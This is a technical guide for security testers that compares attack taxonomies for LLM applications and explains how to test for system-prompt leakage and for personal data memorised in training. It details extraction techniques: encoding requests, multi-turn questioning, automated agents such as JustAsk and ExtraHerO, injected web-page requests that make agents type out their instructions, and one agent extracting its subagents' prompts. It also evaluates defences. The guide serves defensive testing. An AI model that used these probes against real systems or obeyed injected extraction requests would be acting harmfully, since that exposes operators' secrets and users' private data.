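Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out NIST's taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). They group attacks on generative AI by four objectives: breaking availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy, and misuse, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system. They based the taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. According to Cisco, where two of the authors work, the previous edition concentrated on predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast.

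NIST classifies Prompt Extraction (NISTAML.035) as a privacy attack, even if the prompt mentions no person. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field use "privacy" for a model's secrets as well as for people's data. Counting NIST's privacy attacks would therefore overestimate how often personal data leaks.

For personal data, NIST's scheme is more specific than OWASP's, with separate codes for extracting data, leaking information from users' interactions, and compromising connected resources. But the codes aren't always easy to choose between. A memorised address seems to belong under Data Extraction (NISTAML.038). NIST attaches "Training Data Attacks" (NISTAML.037), whose name fits about as well, to a passage about attacks during training, such as poisoning.

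NIST's index lists energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), the category that covers sponge inputs, only under predictive AI. Its diagram for generative AI shows "increased computation" as an attack on availability, but the generative index has no matching code. A tester who has found a sponge input for a chatbot must therefore use either the predictive code or the general one for availability. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so it's worth checking for a correction before copying codes into a report.

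The larger limitation is scope. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the underlying platform to older taxonomies, and they exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. A flood of ordinary requests probably falls outside the scheme, and the cache bug that shows one customer another's chat certainly does.

### MITRE ATLAS: what the attacker does

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), now in version 2026.07, is a catalogue of attackers' techniques. It groups them by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose in using them, such as gaining access or getting stolen data out. Fourteen of the 16 tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. A security team can therefore use one vocabulary to describe an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a manipulated chatbot.

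MITRE has a separate technique for system prompts, T0056, *Extract LLM System Prompt*. In its definition, MITRE notes that a prompt can be part of a provider's competitive advantage. OWASP's 2025 entry does not discuss the loss of that advantage. T0056 covers both getting the model to reveal the prompt and copying it from a configuration file, so the label doesn't show whether the model leaked anything.

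Personal-data leakage comes under T0057, *LLM Data Leakage*, which MITRE defines as getting a model to leak private user data or proprietary information. The information may come from training data, connected sources or other users, so the tester has to record the source separately.

MITRE also rates how mature each technique is. PromptRiskDB's *Extract LLM System Prompt* and *LLM Data Leakage*, which reproduce MITRE's records, list prompt extraction as "feasible" and data leakage as "demonstrated". These ratings apply to the technique in general and do not show whether it will work against a particular shop's assistant.

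ATLAS classifies cost attacks better than NIST's scheme because it separates Denial of AI Service (T0029) from Cost Harvesting (T0034), which gives denial of wallet its own category. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal website that matches threats to several frameworks, lists two subtypes under T0034, Resource-Intensive Queries, which suits sponge inputs, and Agentic Resource Consumption.

Two other ATLAS entries fit badly, though they look relevant. Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) includes inputs that maximise energy consumption, but MITRE marks it as applying only to predictive AI. Financial Harm (T0048.000) concerns theft, fraud, forgery and pressure to hand over money, but someone who runs up a shop's bill may gain nothing from it.

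MITRE describes its techniques as actions by adversaries. This suits a catalogue of attacks, but it leaves no natural category for accidental leaks or runaway software.

### CWE and OWASP's agentic list

CWE has one entry written for language models. CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, describes an application that builds prompts from outside text in such a way that the model cannot distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. This is the weakness behind prompt injection. It can cause some leaks and some runaway computation, but the entry does not classify either one.

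A tester has to classify the four failures under CWE entries written for ordinary software. CWE-798 (Use of Hard-coded Credentials) fits a password that a developer put in the prompt, and CWE-770 (Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling) fits an application that sets no limit on what one account can consume.

MITRE discourages two obvious choices, CWE-200 for exposed information and CWE-400 for uncontrolled resource consumption, because people often use them to record a consequence instead of the mistake that caused it. The same confusion makes OWASP's list awkward, but CWE is the only one of these schemes whose owner warns users about it code by code. Classifying by mistake is harder when a model outputs a memorised address, because there may be no faulty line of code to describe.

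OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers ways in which tool-using agents go wrong, such as Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Cascading Failures (ASI08). None of its ten entries is named after a disclosure or excessive consumption, so the list is more useful for finding the cause of such a failure than for naming it. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* matches cost abuse to Cascading Failures, which is reasonable if one agent's fault spreads to others but fits poorly if a single agent keeps repeating the same search.

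### Academic schemes

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide a system's life into eight stages, from data collection to deployment and maintenance. They began with seed papers, followed their citations, and checked the result against OWASP, ATLAS and NIST. For each representative paper they recorded the stage, the security objective, the attacker's capability, the mechanism and the layer of defence.

The survey's stages are most useful for personal-data leakage because they separate its causes. Memorisation falls under pretraining, document search that ignores access rights falls under retrieval and memory, and badly configured logs fall under deployment. Prompt leakage falls under prompting and inference. The survey also groups attacks by family, with prompt leakage and memorisation under "privacy and extraction" and sponge inputs and floods under "availability and cost abuse".

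*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact scheme for sponge inputs alone. It classifies attacks by bottleneck, meaning the part of the computation whose workload the attacker increases, and records the delivery route separately. A puzzle typed by a user and the same puzzle on a retrieved page have the same bottleneck, token generation, but different delivery routes.

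Gu and colleagues also distinguish sponge inputs from denial of service caused by a high volume of requests. They list factors that determine whether a sponge input causes a system failure, including spare capacity, existing caps, shared queues and how the application handles late answers.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, take a narrower subject, jailbreaks, and sort them in three linked taxonomies: how the attack works, how the defence works, and which failing in the model the attack exploits. They collected 272 papers, used GPT-4.1 to help with a preliminary grouping, and then reviewed the papers and assigned labels by hand. They consider prompt leakage only in connection with jailbreaks. However, their definition of a jailbreak includes prompts that try to violate the instruction hierarchy, so it can cover attempts to extract a system prompt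 if that prompt contains an instruction to keep itself secret.

Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Educational LLMs*, sort 50 attacks by whether they target the model or its infrastructure, and then by how much skill they require. They narrowed 1,542 search results to 60 articles and added ten from a manual search. They excluded studies that dealt only with privacy, so the scheme is a poor guide to how much is known about leaks of personal data.

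The division between model and infrastructure also works badly for failures in the application between them. Zahid and colleagues describe an attack that exploits an assistant that begins an answer, detects a sensitive topic and withdraws the text, which the user may already have read. They class this as an attack on the model, although the fix might be to run the filter before displaying any text.

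They then score the attacks for education with DREAD, a method that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. They rate token smuggling (disguising forbidden text so that a filter misses it), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks as critical. These are all methods of attack, so a school can't use the ranking to decide whether to worry more about leaked student records or a lost service.

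The 2024 survey by Das and colleagues is mainly of historical interest. It divides attacks into security and privacy, and treats leaks of personal information as a separate type. Its comparison of earlier work covers seven types of attack, none of which is prompt leakage or denial of service. It mentions resource consumption only in passing, as one of several risks from the literature.

### The schemes side by side

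The table leaves out the schemes of Hong and colleagues and of Zahid and colleagues, which classify jailbreaks and the difficulty of attacks.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Prompt leakage | Personal-data leakage | Are sponge inputs separate from denial of service? | Do categories exclude one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacker's objective | Privacy, NISTAML.035 | Privacy, several codes | Only for predictive AI, NISTAML.014 | No; prompt injection appears under all four objectives |
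| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | T0056 | T0057 | Partly; a sponge input may serve T0029 or T0034 | No; one attack usually combines several techniques |
| CWE | Developer's mistake | Depends on the prompt's contents | CWE-359, exposure of private personal information | Partly; CWE-405 covers amplification and CWE-770 missing limits | No; broad entries contain narrower ones |
| OWASP agentic list | Ways agents go wrong | No entry by name | No entry by name | No entry for either by name | No |
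| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Stage of the system's life | Prompting and inference | Several stages, depending on the source | No; one family covers both | No, on purpose |
| Gu and colleagues | Computational bottleneck | Out of scope | Out of scope | Yes | Bottleneck and delivery route are separate fields |
| Das and colleagues | Security or privacy | No type | A type of its own | No type for either | No; harmful output is a goal under both |

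Overlap between categories does little harm in a report on a single incident, but it inflates the total when someone adds up the labels. A poisoned web page that makes an assistant reveal its prompt is then counted twice, once as an injection and once as a leak.

### Would two testers choose the same label?

Accounts of how these schemes were developed describe literature reviews, expert discussion and repeated revision, but no trial in which several people independently classified the same findings and compared their answers. Without such a trial, a difference between two companies' figures may reflect who labelled the findings rather than a difference between the applications.

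Damianakis and Psounis came closest with their taxonomy, which classifies how attackers construct an injection. A language model labelled thousands of attack texts and cited the words that justified each label, and the protocol included human verification. However, verifying a suggested label is easier than choosing one unaided, and people may accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves.

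They also had software group attack texts by similarity without seeing the labels. When they instructed it to consider how each text was built, its groups matched the taxonomy about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This is decent evidence that the categories reflect something in the texts. It doesn't show that two testers would agree on the labels, and it isn't evidence about the four failures, because this taxonomy deliberately ignores the attacker's goal.

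A company can run the missing trial itself by having two testers separately label 30 old findings and discuss every disagreement. If they often disagree about the same two codes, they need a written rule for choosing between them.

### Three findings filed under each scheme

Suppose first that a shop's assistant reveals a system prompt containing a database password. NIST's Prompt Extraction, MITRE's T0056 and OWASP's Hidden Context Exposure are closely matching labels for this leak, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would place it at the prompting stage. None of these labels covers the password, which is the serious part. CWE-798 covers it, and would apply even if the prompt had never leaked. Zahid and colleagues' scale rates the attack's difficulty, which would be "low" if one simple request was enough. Das and colleagues have no category for the leak, and Hong and colleagues would include it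 only if the request broke a rule. The agentic list has no obvious entry for it unless somebody uses the password to take over an agent's privileges.

The schemes agree most on the second finding, a home address that the model memorised in training. OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure, NIST's Data Extraction, MITRE's LLM Data Leakage (T0057) and Das and colleagues' personal-information type all describe it, and CWE-359 covers the exposure. Only Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's label, pretraining, indicates what to repair. T0057 would also apply if the address had come from a document search. Zahid and colleagues classify the leak as an attack on the model, while Hong and colleagues count it only if the user had to get past a refusal. The agentic list again has no obvious entry for it.

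The schemes agree less if a customer obtained the address by asking an innocent question. The harm to the person whose address appeared is the same, but NIST and MITRE both define their categories in terms of an attacker, and this case has none.

The schemes differ most in how they classify an agent that repeats a failed search until the month's budget is gone, with no attacker involved. OWASP's Unbounded Consumption and CWE-770 both cover this failure, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang specifically mention agents that enter loops, under deployment and maintenance. NIST excludes it. MITRE's Agentic Resource Consumption matches in name, but it describes an adversary's technique. In the agentic list, Cascading Failures is at best a partial match. Gu and colleagues' bottlenecks describe where the money went, although their subject is attacks. The schemes of Zahid, Hong and Das and their colleagues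 have no suitable category for such an accident.

If a malicious web page had started the loop, NIST and MITRE would both cover it, and NIST would classify it as indirect prompt injection against availability. Most of the logs would look the same either way, so a tester needs to know what started the loop to tell whether it belongs in these two schemes.

### Which scheme to use for which job

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's eight stages are the best starting point for scoping a test. A tester who goes through them will consider logs, stored memories and training data, which are easy to forget when the chat window is the only visible part of the application. The stages include little detail on how to attack each part, so the tester will need ATLAS or a test suite for that.

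ATLAS suits threat modelling, in which a team works out how somebody might attack a system before anyone does. Its tactics let the team follow an attacker from first access to final harm, through the model and the ordinary software around it. The team has to add accidents separately. Gu and colleagues' scheme usefully supplements ATLAS for any application whose computing bill could become a problem.

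CWE is best for recording a weakness because it describes something a developer can change. A finding labelled "prompt extraction" may lead the developer to add another instruction not to reveal the prompt, while one labelled "hard-coded credentials" leads them to move the password out of the prompt. CWE has no good description of the mistake behind memorised data, so a plain sentence about the source is better than a code that doesn't fit.

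None of the schemes is well suited to counting incidents. A count needs rules that place each incident once, include accidents and stay the same from year to year. NIST's objectives come closest, because there are only four and most incidents have an obvious main one. But whoever keeps the count must add accidental incidents, separate personal data from other secrets, and decide how to classify an incident that runs up a large bill without taking the service down. Those changes would largely make it a new scheme, and the four failures defined at the start of this reference would make category headings that are at least as good.

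Using only one scheme saves time and gives people fewer chances to disagree, and a team of two may never use most of the extra codes. But any one scheme has gaps. NIST has no category for the looping agent, and with CWE alone the team can't easily describe the steps an attacker took to reach the password. A workable compromise is to record the consequence of every finding in plain words, add a CWE number where one fits, and add an ATLAS number only if there was an attack. Each code needs its scheme's version beside it, for the same reason that OWASP's codes need their year.

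## Testing for prompt leakage

To test for prompt leakage, a tester has to get hidden instructions out of the application and then check that the model hasn't made them up.

### Preparing the test

Before sending any messages, the tester lists what the prompt must not reveal. For a shop's assistant, the list might include a database password, the parameters of the refund tool, and the rule that lets the assistant refund up to €50 without evidence. An instruction to sound cheerful probably wouldn't need to be secret. Each item on the list needs its own definition of a leak. The password has leaked if its characters appear in the output, even encoded or reversed. The refund rule has leaked if a customer can learn the limit, however the assistant words it.

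The tester then plants a canary in the system prompt. A harmless-looking string, such as a version number, is probably better than one labelled as a secret, because the label may make the model less likely to reveal that string than the text around it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put API keys and tokens in early versions of one test prompt but dropped them, partly because the keys proved impractical to extract. In the final version, their attacks still recovered some of the meaning of the instructions, which a tester looking only for the keys would have missed.

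The next step is to ask for the prompt directly and record the reply. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that their models consistently refused to disclose when asked directly. If one of these prompts leaked later, the new form of the request was probably why. They also checked which formats each model could write. A model that can't write Morse code will pass every Morse code test, even if it doesn't protect its prompt.

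### Four kinds of probe

A direct request is worth trying first because it often works. Zheng and colleagues built JustAsk, an AI agent that chooses among 28 extraction techniques, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. By their count, 33 of the 41 commercial models they attacked leaked their prompts after a single request to reflect on their guidelines. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, plain requests did better than JustAsk when each had three attempts. With ten attempts, plain requests did no better than with three, and JustAsk overtook them. So a tester should ask plainly a few times and then try other techniques.

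The second kind of probe asks for the instructions in another format or code. Sahu and colleagues found that requests for YAML, a format used for configuration files, extracted something from 50% to 96% of the prompts, depending on the model, even though the models had refused direct requests. They think the models treated the request as a formatting task. Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits, worked on only 4% to 26% of the prompts. Base64 is still worth testing because a filter that would detect the prompt in YAML may miss it in Base64.

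Small changes in a request's wording can affect how often it extracts the prompt. For example, adding the word "comment" to a request for one configuration format consistently raised the success rate. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore underestimate the risk. Replies also vary by chance, so each wording needs several runs.

Gradual questioning spreads the request over a conversation. The attacker might first ask what topics the assistant can discuss, then what it declines, and then for the exact rule. The attacker can also make a false claim about the prompt and let the model correct it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, eight models resisted extraction until JustAsk used such conversations, and GPT-5.2-codex took 11 turns.

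JustAsk decides what to try next with a formula that balances techniques that have worked against techniques it has hardly used:

UCB(s) = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the success rate of technique s so far, n is the number of times JustAsk has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts across all techniques. Suppose one technique has worked in four of eight attempts and another has failed in its only attempt. The first then scores about 1.24 and the second about 2.10, so JustAsk tries the second again. A human tester can follow the same principle without the arithmetic by not giving up on a technique after one refusal.

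The last kind of probe infers the prompt from the model's answers to other questions. A method called output2prompt does this with a fixed set of questions, but *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that it recovered well under 1% of the important terms in the prompts of a GPT-4o chatbot. However, a person can often work out a single rule from the assistant's ordinary behaviour. Someone who asks the shop's assistant for refunds of €40, €50 and €60 may learn the refund limit. An instruction to keep the limit secret can't prevent this, because the assistant has to apply the limit.

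Some of the older techniques still work. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) got ChatGPT to give its prompt in German, Korean and Portuguese, among other languages. They also showed that randomness in a model's choice of words doesn't prevent extraction. PLeak (2024) develops its queries on a substitute model before sending them to the target, while Raccoon (2024) uses a catalogue of handwritten queries. When Zheng and colleagues gave each method three attempts at a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, Raccoon's best result on DeepSeek V3 had a similarity of 0.95 to the original, compared with 0.75 for JustAsk. On GPT-4o, JustAsk scored slightly higher, at 0.73 to Raccoon's 0.70. A catalogue of old probes is therefore an easy and useful first test, but passing it doesn't show that an application is safe.

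### Inspecting an agent's actions

Many assistants now do things that the user sees only in part, such as filling in forms or calling tools. Li and colleagues found that prompts are harder to extract from these assistants. They tested an older attack on 150 prompts, ranging from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to real commercial prompts, some about 4,000 tokens long. The attack performed worse as the prompts became longer and more structured, and worse still when the attacker could see only the final answer and not the model's reasoning or tool calls.

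Li and colleagues then attacked six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a computer. They displayed the extraction request as text on a web page, and when the attack worked, the agent typed out its instructions. Five older attacks recovered none of the important terms in 24 of the 30 combinations of attack and agent. Their attack, ExtraHerO, recovered between 4% and 77% of them, depending on the agent.

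ExtraHerO starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, tools, rules and an output format, and fills it in one part at a time. After each reply, one model notes what is still missing and another writes the next query. A third stops the process when replies add few new words and the notes hardly change. If the notes stay the same but new words keep appearing, it treats the text as probably made up and restarts.

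Testers should record every action an agent takes, including the text it types into forms and the arguments it passes to tools. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) illustrates this, although it concerns private data instead of system prompts. After the researchers added a defensive instruction to a GPT-4o agent, the extraction rate through text echoed by a tool fell from 100% to 20%, but the rate through the arguments the agent passed to the tool fell only from 99% to 46%. Checking only the echoed text would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

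Agents can also extract prompts from one another. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own prompt and those of its subagents. The main agent disclosed its prompt, but the subagents at first refused. When the researchers told the main agent to use extraction techniques, it obtained the subagents' prompts too, for a total of five prompts and 6,973 tokens. Testers of such systems should therefore probe each component both directly and through the main agent.

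### Scoring what comes out

If the canary appears in the output, the prompt has leaked. Otherwise, the tester has to compare the output with the real prompt, and some common comparison methods are misleading.

Li and colleagues give an example with two supposed extractions of an instruction telling an agent to open a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One reverses the meaning, telling the agent to refuse to do each of these things. The other keeps the meaning but uses different words and a structured layout. The reversed version scores 59.11 out of 100 on BLEU, a metric developed for machine translation, while the faithful version scores 2.54.

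BLEU measures how many of the candidate's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the original. If punctuation marks count as words, the reversed sentence shares 24 of its 31 words with the original, 20 of its 30 pairs, 16 of its 29 triples and 12 of its 28 runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions together and takes the fourth root:

(24/31 × 20/30 × 16/29 × 12/28)^(1/4) ≈ 0.591

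The penalty for candidates shorter than the original doesn't apply here. The calculation gives "refuse" no more weight than any other word. The faithful version scores badly because it uses "appointments" instead of "meetings" and shares few runs of words with the original. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, does little better, giving the reversed version 96.72 and the faithful one 86.53.

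Li and colleagues propose measuring three things instead:

- **Fidelity** is the similarity between the extracted prompt and the original. They prefer to compare the meaning of whole texts and to count how many of the original's important terms appear in the extraction.
- **Functionality** is the similarity between the answers a system gives to ordinary questions under each of the two prompts.
- **Adversarial utility** is the success rate of a later attack that uses the extracted prompt, minus its success rate without that prompt.

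Counting important terms has weaknesses too. The reversed sentence about the calendar still contains "calendar", "meetings" and "summary". The count also does not penalize invented content. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, ExtraHerO correctly recovered a stock-control bot's tools and its threshold of ten units, but added duties the original never mentioned, such as regulatory compliance and supplier reliability. It still received the full 100 for important terms.

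Measuring functionality would reveal the reversed sentence at once, because an agent following it would refuse to summarise any meetings. Functionality is also the best measure for a company worried about a competitor copying its assistant, because the competitor needs instructions that work and may not care about the exact wording.

Adversarial utility comes closest to measuring harm, but it needs a fair comparison. In Li and colleagues' chatbot test, a prompt injection succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO. But they also changed the injection's wording, from telling the model to ignore its instructions to presenting the demand as a harmless acknowledgement. Even the prompt extracted by output2prompt, which had recovered almost none of the important terms, raised the success rate to 41%, so some of the gain may have come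 from the new wording. A tester could measure how much by using that wording with an unrelated prompt of similar length.

Many testers use a second language model to judge the replies. Sahu and colleagues gave theirs the original prompt, the request and the reply, and told it to count paraphrases and fragments as leaks. This catches leaks that exact matching misses, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a full password from a vague mention of a policy. Sahu and colleagues had people check a sample of the verdicts but don't report how often the people agreed with the model. A tester should also check some verdicts by hand, and record which items on the list leaked.

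### Did all 41 models really leak their prompts?

Zheng and colleagues report that JustAsk succeeded against all 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts on each. They didn't have the real prompts for most of these models, so they measured how closely different extractions agreed. To do this, they converted each extraction into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. They averaged the agreement between repeated uses of one technique and the agreement between different techniques, and counted an average of at least 0.7 as success.

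The success rate depends heavily on that threshold. It would have been 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

The main problem is that a model can invent the same prompt consistently, and a stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. In the paper's worked example, two replies describe an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. They score 0.891, but almost any modern assistant could write such a description from its training. Zheng and colleagues classify 68% of their extractions as weak, meaning they contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines of this kind. Only Grok gave them the actual text.

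Some of the models may have had no system prompt to leak. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A model called directly may have no system prompt unless the provider adds one. The most successful technique, asking the model to reflect on its guidelines, would get a fluent answer whether or not the model had a system prompt.

Several details make invention more plausible:

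- Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training on other companies' outputs. If so, that part of the answer came from training and not from a hidden prompt.
- StepFun's Step3 attributed itself to three different developers depending on the question, but still passed with an agreement score of 0.77.
- Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document to quote.
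- The 11-turn conversation with GPT-5.2-codex ended with the model filling in a "fictional" template, and the researchers counted this as an extraction.

None of this proves that a particular model had no prompt, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement instead of accuracy.

JustAsk includes some checks against real text. The best result is a similarity of 0.94 between its version of a Claude Code subagent's prompt and the text that others had recovered by decompiling the software. This is good evidence that JustAsk found a real prompt, but it covers only one short prompt, in a product already known to have one, and the main agent had cooperated from the start. The score would also be more informative if compared with the score for an unrelated coding agent's prompt, since instructions for similar tools tend to resemble one another.

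Other checks gave 0.89 for Grok, whose developer had published its prompt, 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI, and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and accuracy in tests with known prompts. This suggests that agreement is a useful guide to accuracy when there is a prompt, but testers can't use it to determine whether there is one.

So JustAsk can recover the substance of real prompts from some deployed products, but the 100% figure shouldn't be read as the share of commercial models that leak. A tester with access to the application can check whether an extracted prompt is real by running the same probes on a copy without the system prompt. If the same guidelines come out, the model is probably making them up. An outsider can look for facts that the model couldn't have learned in training. The ChatGPT prompt that Zhang, Carlini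 and Ippolito extracted gave the current date as 1 November 2023 and the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2022. The date almost certainly came from the context, because a correct guess would have been very unlikely.

### What defences achieve

The simplest defence is output filtering, in which software blocks any reply that overlaps with the system prompt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering had no detected leaks in 500 rounds of automated attack. A defence with several layers did equally well. Every defence that depended on the model itself had a critical leak in fewer than 300 rounds.

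Other results are less encouraging, because an attacker can ask for a paraphrase. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on four small or old models against two automated attacks. The attacks reproduced between 73% and 95% of the prompts exactly without a defence, and between 0% and 19% with the filter. But the text that got through the filter was still partly similar in meaning to the original, scoring 0.33 to 0.63, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 without the filter. A filter can therefore be very good at protecting a password, which is useless when paraphrased, but much worse at protecting a refund policy, which is still informative in other words.

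PromptKeeper is a more elaborate output defence that uses statistical tests to detect leaks and replaces a suspicious reply with one generated from a dummy prompt. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, it kept the similarity at or below 0.22. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) also found that it protected prompts better than added instructions did.

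Adding protective instructions to a prompt is popular because it takes almost no effort. Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds on four models. A short request not to share the configuration reduced the average similarity between the extracted and original prompts from 0.719 to 0.676 (6.0%), though it slightly increased similarity for Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction, which listed known extraction techniques and told the model how to respond, reduced the average to 0.587 (18.4%). These percentages don't show how many fewer attacks succeeded.

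Another difficulty is that the researchers built the "original" prompts from what the same models had earlier said about themselves. A model might therefore produce something similar by describing its usual behaviour, without revealing anything from the prompt. Even a perfect defence might not have brought the score close to zero, so the percentages may understate the effect of both instructions.

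A defence can also look effective on one measure of leakage and barely worth using on another. When Li and colleagues added an instruction not to disclose the prompt, ExtraHerO's recovery of important terms fell from 50% to 15%, but its overall similarity score fell only from 81 to 73.

Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite their system prompts. The new versions forbade partial disclosure, told the model to refuse requests that would reveal the secret, and put confidentiality above any other instruction. The table shows the share of prompts that leaked before and after this rewriting:

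| Model | YAML, before | YAML, after | Base64, before | Base64, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 63% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 54% | 9% | 4% |
| Mistral Small | 66% | 24% | 21% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 50% | 29% | 26% | 0% |

The improvement is real but uneven, and a 63% leak rate is still too high to count as protection. The same model rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks, so an independent judge would make the result more convincing.

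A different approach is to look for suspicious patterns in the user's messages. Nayan and colleagues' system, AdvGuard, gives each message a risk score and groups similar messages. Once a group has 30 messages, AdvGuard checks whether the pattern looks like an extraction attempt. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary conversations, it caught all the attack messages and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

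At the upper end of that range, AdvGuard would wrongly flag about 340 messages a day at a shop that receives 10,000 harmless ones. It can also block the rest of a session, so some customers would lose more than one reply. The check on groups of messages comes too late to stop an attacker who needs fewer than 30. Before that check, AdvGuard depends on the risk score for individual messages, which caught at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests but only 69% in another. AdvGuard doesn't detect requests hidden in retrieved documents, and an attacker can spread messages over several accounts.

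Proxy prompts keep the readable original out of the model's context. ProxyPrompt, for example, replaces it with numbers optimised to produce the same behaviour. This requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an ordinary API can't do it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* found that two methods of this general type protected prompts well but left the applications less usable than added instructions did. The paper attributes this to their assumption that a limited set of example inputs and outputs can capture everything a prompt does. A shop's assistant might handle ordinary returns well but mishandle a rare request that the examples didn't cover.

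The most reliable defence is still OWASP's recommendation to move secrets out of the prompt and enforce the prompt's rules in ordinary software. A company can't do this if its secret is the wording of the prompt itself. The other defences can make copying harder, but a determined competitor will probably still learn a good deal.

### Fixing and retesting

After a fix, the tester repeats all the probes, including those that failed the first time. In Sahu and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the prompts reduced most leak rates, but the rate for Pig Latin requests to Llama 3 8B rose from 43% to 48%, and the rate for requests for a fake system log from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 15% to 21%. The tester should also add new wordings, since a developer may have written the fix with the old ones in mind.

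The retest needs a new canary, because the old one may survive in a log or stored memory and appear even though the current prompt is safe. It also needs ordinary customer questions, because an assistant that refuses to explain the returns policy will leak less but won't give customers the help it was built to give. If a real password appeared during the test, the company has to replace it as well as move it out of the prompt, because the tester may not have been the first person to extract it.

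## Testing for personal data memorised in training

Memorised personal data is in the model's weights, where nobody can look it up. To show that a model has memorised an address, a tester therefore has to know that the address was in the training data and estimate how often the model would have guessed it anyway. Testing for prompt leakage is different because the system prompt is in the model's input each time the application runs, so the tester can compare whatever leaks with the original.

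### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a model to give each next token of the training text a higher probability. The model can do this for most text by learning general patterns such as grammar. But a phone number follows almost no pattern, so the model can predict its digits reliably only by memorising them.

Each time a piece of text is repeated in the training data, the model is adjusted to it again. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models whose training data included emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. Together, the tests recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in the training data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times, or about 27%. The recovery rate stayed below 1% up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. An address can easily occur 50 times if it is in a signature that every reply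 quotes.

Larger models memorise more. Four of the seven models had the same training data and design and differed only in size. Of these, the model with 1.4 billion parameters produced 263 real addresses per run, compared with 6 for the model with 160 million.

Giving the model more context can also extract more memorised text. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, gave a fine-tuned model the start of 100-token training passages and asked for the rest. It completed 0.11% of them exactly when given 30 tokens and 0.38% when given 70, partly because the longer prompt left fewer tokens to predict. In *The Model's Language Matters* (Mishra, Boutet and Magnana, 2025), longer prompts extracted more from a small model fine-tuned on Italian medical text, but the count for an English one levelled off early and then fell. A tester should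 therefore try several prompt lengths.

### Extraction, association and membership inference

Memorised text is extractable if a prompt can make the model reproduce it. The prompt could contain nearly all of the text, so a useful definition also states how much context the model received. Mishra and colleagues describe k-extractability, where k is the length of the input needed to extract a sequence, so a lower k means the sequence leaks more easily.

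Researchers define "extractable" differently. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, call data extractable only if it appears after a generic request, such as one for a list of phone numbers. Others use the term for data that appears when the model is given the exact text that preceded it in training, which is a much easier test for the model. A report should therefore describe the prompt rather than only call the data extractable.

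Association means using a person's name to extract a personal detail about them, for example by asking the model to complete "The email of Maria Lopez is". This is closer to what a stalker would try, because a stalker knows the name but probably not the training text.

Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. The tester usually checks whether the model is more confident about that record than about similar ones. A positive result can be harmful by itself, since a record's presence in a clinic's training data may reveal that somebody was a patient there.

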